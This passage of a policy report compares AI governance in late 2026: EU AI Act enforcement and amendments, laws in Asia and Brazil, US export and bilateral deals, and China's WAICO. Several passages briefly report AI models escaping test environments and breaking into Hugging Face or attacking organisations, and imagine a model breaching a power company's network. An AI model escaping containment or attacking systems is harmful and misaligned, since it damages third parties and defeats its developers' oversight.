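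But in 2026, EU lawmakers wrote that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU, so it will probably remain voluntary.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. An April copy of the list had 28 full signatories. Eight of those were no longer listed by September, but none was a major model developer.

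Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. No Chinese company has signed, although Chinese models are widely available in Europe. Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the safety chapter. One of the nine, Mistral, never published the framework it promised in Seoul. If any of its models is above the threshold, it must now give the AI Office such a document.

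### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The most demanding part of the act was due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version of the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The package became law on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

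The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments.

| Start date | Duties | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of prohibited uses; staff training in AI | Apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Apply, but developers have until August 2027 for models released before the start date |
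| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement powers | Apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; older systems must mark AI-generated content | Apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed by a year |

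The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". This reasoning is hard to fault, since a company can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough without a standard that defines the required accuracy.

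The delay will still have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers therefore have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then alter them as little as possible. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Lawmakers also relaxed several smaller duties. Companies now only have to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. Mid-sized firms get some of the relief that small firms already had. Most rules on AI in machinery will move to a separate law on machine safety.

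Other amendments made the act stricter. The new ban on sexual deepfakes covers apps designed to make them. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to undress someone in a photograph and the developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes a significant expansion of the AI Office's powers. The office now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect company premises and order access to these systems.

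### The first months of enforcement

For a year, until 2 August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the EU AI Act but the Commission couldn't punish them for breaches. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff as these powers took effect.

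The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent out a "Simple request for information", which the lawyer Mätzler described as more complex than its title suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). A Commission spokesman told reporters that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

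In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

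In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined any developer of a general-purpose model.

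Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that this is what they were doing. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers were thinking of planned trials, and these models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

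The article on systemic risk gives the Commission a good answer to the companies' argument. It requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But if the companies' argument prevails, the EU will be unable to act on some of the most serious incidents until a model is on sale.

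Another difficulty is that the AI Office depends on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups asked the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond asking questions and evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market.

National enforcement is further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point for the act, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai. These offices will supervise most high-risk systems.

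### Why other countries might follow

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule. Other governments may copy EU laws, as Brazil did in 2018 when it based much of its data protection law on the EU's.

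The first route should work better for models than for the products built on them. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so any testing it does for the AI Office also benefits users in Nairobi. Hiring software is easier to vary by market, because a company can give its European customers human oversight and detailed logs and sell a cheaper version without them elsewhere.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the act were likely to influence both companies' behaviour outside the EU and other countries' laws. They expected the effect on companies to be strongest among large American firms with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that prediction properly until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

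Their study was also a forecast made before the law existed, so it doesn't measure how much other countries have borrowed. That would require tracing individual clauses back to the EU text and ruling out other sources. Comparing four laws gives a rougher answer.

| Country | Status | Similar to the EU act | Missing or much weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Heavier duties for sensitive uses; labels; a compute threshold | Prohibited uses; large fines |
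| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Very little | Risk groups, prohibited uses, fines |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems | Risk groups; conformity assessment; labels | Fines set in the law as a share of turnover |
| Brazil | Still a bill | Prohibited uses; high-risk duties; turnover-based fines | EU-style product certification |

### South Korea and Japan

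South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law singles out "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, much as the EU AI Act does. Companies that provide such systems must have a plan for managing risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, and keep people in charge. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

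The Korean law's penalties are much lower than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The EU's lowest ceiling for a large company, €7.5 million, is hundreds of times higher. A large developer might comply with the Korean law to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry, but the fine is too small to be much of a reason. Unlike the EU Act, the Korean law does not ban any uses of AI outright, and much of its text is about promoting the industry.

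South Korea's compute threshold shows why it is difficult to prove that a country copied a rule from the EU. Like the EU, South Korea has extra safety duties for the largest models, but it set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had also used 10²⁶. South Korean officials may have taken the idea of a threshold from the EU and the number from the US, or both from the US.

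South Korea's duties for high-risk uses of AI took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the equivalent duties will take effect under the EU AI Act, which the South Korean law supposedly copied. Other governments that want to know how such rules work in practice will have to look to South Korea first.

Japan chose a different approach. Its AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, set up a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies must make an effort to cooperate, but the act contains no fine for those that don't. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime continue to apply.

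Japan's approach is much closer to India's guidelines than to the EU act. Japanese officials knew the European law well, and Japan has close trade ties with the EU, so its government clearly considered the EU model and declined it. Japanese companies that sell AI in Europe still have to follow the EU act.

### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk ones that closely resembles the EU's. Providers must mark AI-generated content and make clear when people are dealing with a machine. Systems already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

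Vietnam's lawmakers changed the EU model as they drafted their AI law. An early version had a fourth group for unacceptable risk, as in the EU, but the final law has a general list of prohibited acts instead. It also lets the government set the amount of fines. Conformity assessments may protect people less well in Vietnam because their usefulness depends on the authority that checks them, and Vietnam is a one-party state with no independent regulator like those in many EU countries.

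Brazil's bill has the most in common with the EU act. The Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would prohibit some uses of AI, impose stricter duties on high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of a company's turnover in Brazil. It relies on impact assessments rather than the EU's system of certifying products.

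In some ways the Brazilian Senate's bill goes further than the EU act. It would give people affected by high-risk systems broad rights to an explanation and to human review. It would also require developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training, whereas the EU act mainly requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Senate removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list before the vote, after strong opposition. The bill is not binding until the Chamber of Deputies approves it.

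So far, the EU's way of classifying AI has spread further than its penalties. South Korea, Vietnam and the Brazilian Senate all adopted the principle that riskier uses deserve stricter rules. American standards officials and the OECD had also promoted risk-based approaches, so the principle was not exclusively European. Vietnam's conformity assessment is the clearest sign of direct EU influence, because a government starting from general principles would be less likely to arrive at that procedure.

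Companies may also welcome laws that partly copy the EU AI Act. If South Korea and Vietnam ask for risk assessments and documentation similar to the EU's, a developer can reuse some of the work it did for the EU. But the laws' categories don't match exactly, and neither country accepts a European assessment automatically.

### Does the act divide markets or unite them?

Critics say the act makes AI more expensive in Europe and encourages companies to launch products elsewhere first. When Meta refused to sign the code, it said Europe was "heading down the wrong" path on AI. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, says the Omnibus was partly a response to concerns from industry and member states. The strongest evidence for the critics is the EU's own concession in the Omnibus that compliance had proved harder than it expected.

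The claim that the act keeps products out of Europe has less support. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU in 2024, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta held back a model the same year mainly because of uncertainty over data protection. These cases show that European regulation can divide markets, but not that the AI Act has done so. Its high-risk rules, which would affect the most companies, haven't taken effect.

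The American government has also applied pressure. It accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, Bertuzzi reported, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. Some Europeans saw the Omnibus as a concession to him. The details don't fit that explanation very well, because lawmakers postponed rules that affect European banks, hospitals and manufacturers as much as American firms, and kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the amendments as part of a wider programme to make European companies more competitive.

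The act's defenders reply that without it, companies could have faced 27 national laws. Several member states were already considering their own rules when the Commission made its proposal, and lawmakers based the act on the EU's power to keep its internal market open. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, makes this case in *Safer and more transparent AI*, which describes the act as creating a single market with harmonised rules. A start-up in Lisbon can follow one law and sell in Warsaw, which matters more to a small company than to Google, which could afford lawyers in every member state.

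This is a good argument, but it depends on what member states would have done without the act, and some would probably have passed no AI law at all. The single rulebook is also incomplete. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, which includes a new criminal offence for harmful deepfakes, and national authorities could interpret the high-risk rules differently. Lawmakers reduced that risk for products from the largest developers by giving the AI Office more cases, but not for most hiring or credit software.

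The act reduces fragmentation within the EU but may increase it internationally. A Texas company that wants European customers has one more set of rules to follow than it had in 2023, although without the act it could have faced a different set in each of the 27 member states.

European officials no longer rely on other countries copying the act. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, officials in Brussels hope that Trump's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections will make a global agreement easier. Von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered an opportunity to discuss a global agreement, but that it would take time.

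## The United States: national policy, exports and bilateral deals

The American government spent 2026 making smaller agreements on AI, while European officials hope for a global one. It promotes American AI systems abroad, recruits partners for a supply-chain alliance, and has agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. At home it relies mostly on voluntary promises from companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the reasoning for this approach in his New Delhi speech in February.

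### Why Kratsios rejects global governance

Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but suspected that only the names had changed. He said too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades.

He argued that fear gives officials an excuse to centralise, and that central control makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also said that rules about speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted governments to regulate AI nationally instead, by updating existing laws sector by sector, because AI governance has to fit "the particular needs and interests of particular people".

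The rest of the speech was about sovereignty. Kratsios argued that no country can build the whole AI "stack" alone, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and that any country that tries will fall behind. He said a country becomes sovereign by owning and using the best technology available, which he made clear was American, while its own companies catch up.

### How well the argument holds up

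Much of this is reasonable. A hospital regulator knows more about diagnostic software than an international committee does, and India's experts also preferred to rely on existing laws. But some problems cross borders. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and a regulator in another country could have done little about a test run by an American company. The American government evidently recognizes this, since it agreed with China on an incident channel seven months after the speech.

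Kratsios also offered a false choice by describing international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. The New Delhi Declaration is close to symbolic, so it can't impose central control on anyone. He left out bodies that do practical work without any power over their members, such as the international network of AI safety institutes, which his own government had hosted in San Diego two months earlier.

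The history of nuclear power doesn't clearly support him either. From the 1950s the United States exported reactors on condition that buyers accept safeguards against military use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency took over much of the inspection. International control made it easier for American companies to sell reactors.

The administration has not applied his principle of local governance inside the United States. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argued that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules, which is very similar to the EU's argument for having one AI Act instead of 27 national laws.

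### Endorsing the declaration anyway

Kratsios didn't mention the New Delhi Declaration in his speech, so the American reasons for endorsing it have to be inferred. The American delegation almost certainly knew the final wording, which avoided the language of safety and risk that he objected to. Most of the text concerns the spread of useful AI, which he had come to promote.

The United States was also trying to win over India, the summit's host. The two governments had announced a trade deal earlier that month, and India joined the American supply-chain alliance on the day of the speech. Refusing to sign in Paris had done Washington little harm, but refusing in New Delhi would have embarrassed India over a text that imposed no obligations.

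### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to propose complete export packages, which the Commerce Department assesses with other departments. Each package must include chips and data centre equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the government help they need, and the sale must still comply with American export controls.

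In New Delhi, Kratsios announced several additions. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes who will run them.

| Addition | Run by | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | Commerce Department | Buyers want to develop their own AI companies |
| New financing | Treasury, through a World Bank fund; the Export-Import Bank and other agencies | Chips, power and data centres are expensive |
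| Tech Prosperity Corps | Peace Corps | Many countries lack people who can install and run the systems |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | The standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI | Agents need to be secure and work with one another |

Suppose a health ministry in West Africa wants software that reads chest X-rays. An American group could supply the computers and the model, and include a local company that adapts the software to the country's languages. An American bank could lend the money, and volunteers could help clinics start using the software. For a ministry with little money and few engineers, this would be more useful than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. But it is only a plan, and neither Kratsios nor the White House said how much money would be available.

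The United States stands to gain commercially if other countries follow its advice to buy American AI. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year. The companies need foreign customers to recoup that spending. He denied seeking to lock buyers in to one vendor, but a package that combines chips, models and applications is harder to replace piece by piece than parts bought separately.

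His claim that American services are more cost-effective than their rivals for nearly every use is also doubtful. Anyone can download capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and a government with suitable computers may prefer a good free model to a better one it has to pay for.

The programme is less hostile to international bodies than the speech was. The fund operates through the World Bank, although the United States is the bank's largest shareholder and has far more influence there than in the UN General Assembly. If American exports depend on NIST's agent standards, foreign buyers will follow common technical rules written mainly by American companies, without any treaty.

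### Pax Silica

Alongside the exports programme, which deals with customers, the United States has an alliance called Pax Silica that deals with suppliers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who was also in the New Delhi delegation. When India joined on 20 February 2026, the other members were Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

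Members sign a political declaration, not a treaty. They agree to protect sensitive technology, reduce excessive dependence on any one source, and work together on reliable supplies of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The main worry is China, which refines most of the world's rare earths and has restricted their export. The declaration does not oblige members to buy from each other, and there is no body to settle disputes.

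The alliance's membership matters more than these loose terms. Japan makes many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory chips, and the Gulf states have energy and money for data centres. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important links in the supply chain, took part in the launch and had still not signed by February. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

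India was not among the alliance's founders, which opposition politicians in Delhi treated as a diplomatic failure. It has a large share of the world's chip designers but is only starting to manufacture chips, so it hopes membership will attract factories. Joining didn't require India to give up other partners. In 2026 it also chaired BRICS, whose members, including China and Russia, had called in 2025 for the UN to lead on AI governance. A government's preferred approach to AI rules therefore can't be inferred from its membership of an American alliance.

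### Access to American models after Evian

The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026 ended with leaders discussing access to the leading American models for "trusted partners". It mentions no agreed list of partners or conditions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the summit, to which China was not invited, to call for an American-led coalition that would set international rules, and Canada supported them.

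The subject was urgent because the week before, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, cutting off every foreign user. There can be good reasons for such an order, since a model that is very good at hacking could do great damage in the wrong hands. But allies with trusted status might be able to use the same model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

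But the order also exposed a weakness in the argument Kratsios had made four months earlier, when he told delegates of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." That is largely true of a data centre on a country's own soil, or of an open model whose files it has downloaded. But customers reach the most capable American models through a subscription, which the US government can cut off. A bank in Nairobi that builds its fraud checks on such a model can use the best technology but has no control over it.

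The split between American and Chinese AI is less clear-cut than The Next Web concluded. It called the split structural, with the United States gathering wealthy democracies around its models while China offered its own cheaply to everyone else. But Pax Silica includes two non-democracies, Qatar and the Emirates, as well as India, which is not wealthy. Three months after Evian, the American and Chinese leaders also agreed to set up a bilateral AI dialogue.

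### Voluntary rules at home

On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while researchers normally use it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so the Accord is broader than its title suggests. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

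The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they should check against are settled.

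Outside audits would still improve on the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide whether outsiders would take part. Their value depends largely on details such as whether auditors can see unreleased models and publish what they find. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also has some influence over the result, as the history of financial auditing shows.

Members of Congress want to go further. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

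| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when a model harms third parties in ways its developer did not intend; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

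The MONITOR Act would go further than the EU's AI Act, which makes developers report to the AI Office before a release but doesn't make them wait for permission. None of the three bills is law, and any that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take another 18 months to start.

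For now, the binding rules are state laws. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold South Korea also chose. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

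In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and none of the three new proposals would override stronger state laws. Because most of the leading American developers are based in California, that state's legislature currently has more legal power than the federal government over how they document their safety work, which a foreign government will miss if it negotiates only with Washington.

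### The agreement with China

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their separate accounts match closely but not completely. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

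| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States shortly before the visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within those trade talks, but the Biden administration had already sent officials to meet Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed the Geneva meeting, so if the two sides promise to meet again, it is worth checking whether they do.

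An incident channel could be very useful. If an American company lost control of a model during a test and the model broke into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers. A call from Washington within the hour to explain what had happened would make those officials less likely to treat it as a hostile act by the American government, and could also help the power company protect itself.

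The two sides have not publicly settled how this would work. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

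Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the US-China AI talks in November should cover. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Then they would need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side stays silent. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said the September talks had been too short to cover such details.

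The US government can warn Beijing about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident, and Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report them. California does require reports, but its usual deadline of 15 days is far too long for an emergency call to Beijing.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share testing methods. A longer version of the story on ChinaTechNews says these were methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

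Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to always remain under human control. It doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account contains no military agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

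As of 5 December, there is no public confirmation that the dialogue held its November session. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had also suggested that the promised "exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting, in which case both governments could argue that they had kept their word. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

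The two governments clearly agree that the dialogue and the channel should exist, and that people should stay in control of AI. Only the American side has described an agreement on military decisions. It would go well beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded the 2024 agreement in its written account of the meeting, but the new one rests on a television interview, so it is safer to treat it as a statement of American policy until China confirms it.

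Relations are also fragile. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought this would test the détente. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. This is plausible, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline, set up in 1963, throughout the Cold War. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to specify who will answer calls on the hotline.

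### Do bilateral deals replace wider ones?

The agreement with China fills a gap in how countries handle AI incidents. The two countries have most of the world's leading developers, but China isn't in the international network of AI safety institutes, and the network's first joint guidance doesn't cover incident monitoring. A summit of a hundred countries couldn't handle an urgent, partly secret warning either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, but analysts it cited valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

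Bilateral deals also don't explain why the United States turned away from broader agreements. It refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, five months before the exports programme began and well over a year before the dialogue with China. Without these deals, it would probably have done less on AI abroad rather than more at the UN.

The effect on help for poorer countries is more worrying. In New Delhi, the UN secretary-general asked for a shared global fund, while the United States announced its own financing, tied to American exports. A country may get a data centre sooner with American financing. But governments that negotiate separately for loans and trusted access have less reason to push together for common terms, and a small country bargaining alone with Washington is in a weak position.

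The United States also took the dispute over plant genes into trade talks, and placing the AI dialogue there carries a similar risk. Either side can withhold cooperation on incidents to win a concession on tariffs or chips. However, trade talks also give the AI dialogue senior officials and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks of 2024 lacked.

Other countries have no part in the channel, although a model that escapes from an American or Chinese company could just as easily damage a hospital in Brazil. The Chinese commentary called for more countries to have a voice but did not suggest how. Once an emergency is over, the two governments could share technical details of the incident with the institutes' network, whose members could then warn others and test their own models for the same fault.

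## China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any country can join, two months before it agreed to an incident channel with the United States. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries signed by the end of the month. The United States and its main allies did not sign. Some analysts see WAICO as a rival bloc under Chinese leadership, and others see it as a development body for countries that richer governments had neglected.

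### From a list of principles to an organisation

President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It was a statement of principles, with no organisation to implement it. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, identifies two of these principles as groundwork for WAICO. The first is that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI. The second is that AI should develop as a global public good within the framework of the United Nations.

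On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same time. The plan's principles, as Guey and colleagues translate them, are benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

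China's description of WAICO's work changed over the following year. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, expected it to start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. By the time governments signed, China was emphasizing practical help. SESEC lists the priorities as training and access to AI, matching countries that need a technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN.

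Few other details emerged before the signing. No country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues checked whether WAICO had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave it one point out of five. The text of the agreement signed a month later provides for all five.

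*Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a side room at a UN conference in Geneva in July where Chinese officials and executives promoted their country's open-source AI to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. All three countries signed at the ceremony in Shanghai soon afterwards.

The signing took place the day before the 2026 World AI Conference opened. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended, which means that many governments attended without signing. Like the New Delhi summit, the conference was also a trade fair, with more than 1,100 companies and about $3 billion in intended purchases.

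### What the agreement sets up

The text of the agreement is public, and SESEC cites a copy on the Digital Watch website. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains its main articles.

| Subject | Article | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | 2 | Make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between countries, and deal with risks together |
| Scope | 3 | Civilian AI only |
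| Organs | 5 and 6 | A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out |
| Voting | 7 | Consensus or, if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Funding | 9 | Annual contributions, donations that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| Membership | 10 | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications |
| Entry into force | 15 | Three ratifications |
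| Withdrawal | 17 | At least one year's notice, with any debts still payable |

Each member's vote has equal weight, so China's counts the same as Lesotho's. If all 37 signatories ratify, the Council will need at least 25 members present to decide anything. With only 25 present, 17 votes would be enough, so a minority of the membership could pass a decision.

Magliveras worries more about the early days, because WAICO can start with only three members. His calculation that one vote could then carry a decision is right only if one of two members abstains and the rules ignore abstentions, since two-thirds of two is two. His broader concern is still sound, because the Council has yet to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and the first few countries to ratify could settle both before most signatories have a vote.

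Members' contributions will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund the body that recommends AI suppliers to poorer countries. The Council would have to judge whether that was a conflict of interest.

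China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the 29 original signatories founding members (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), although signing alone doesn't bind them. It is unclear whether three countries had ratified the agreement by early December 2026.

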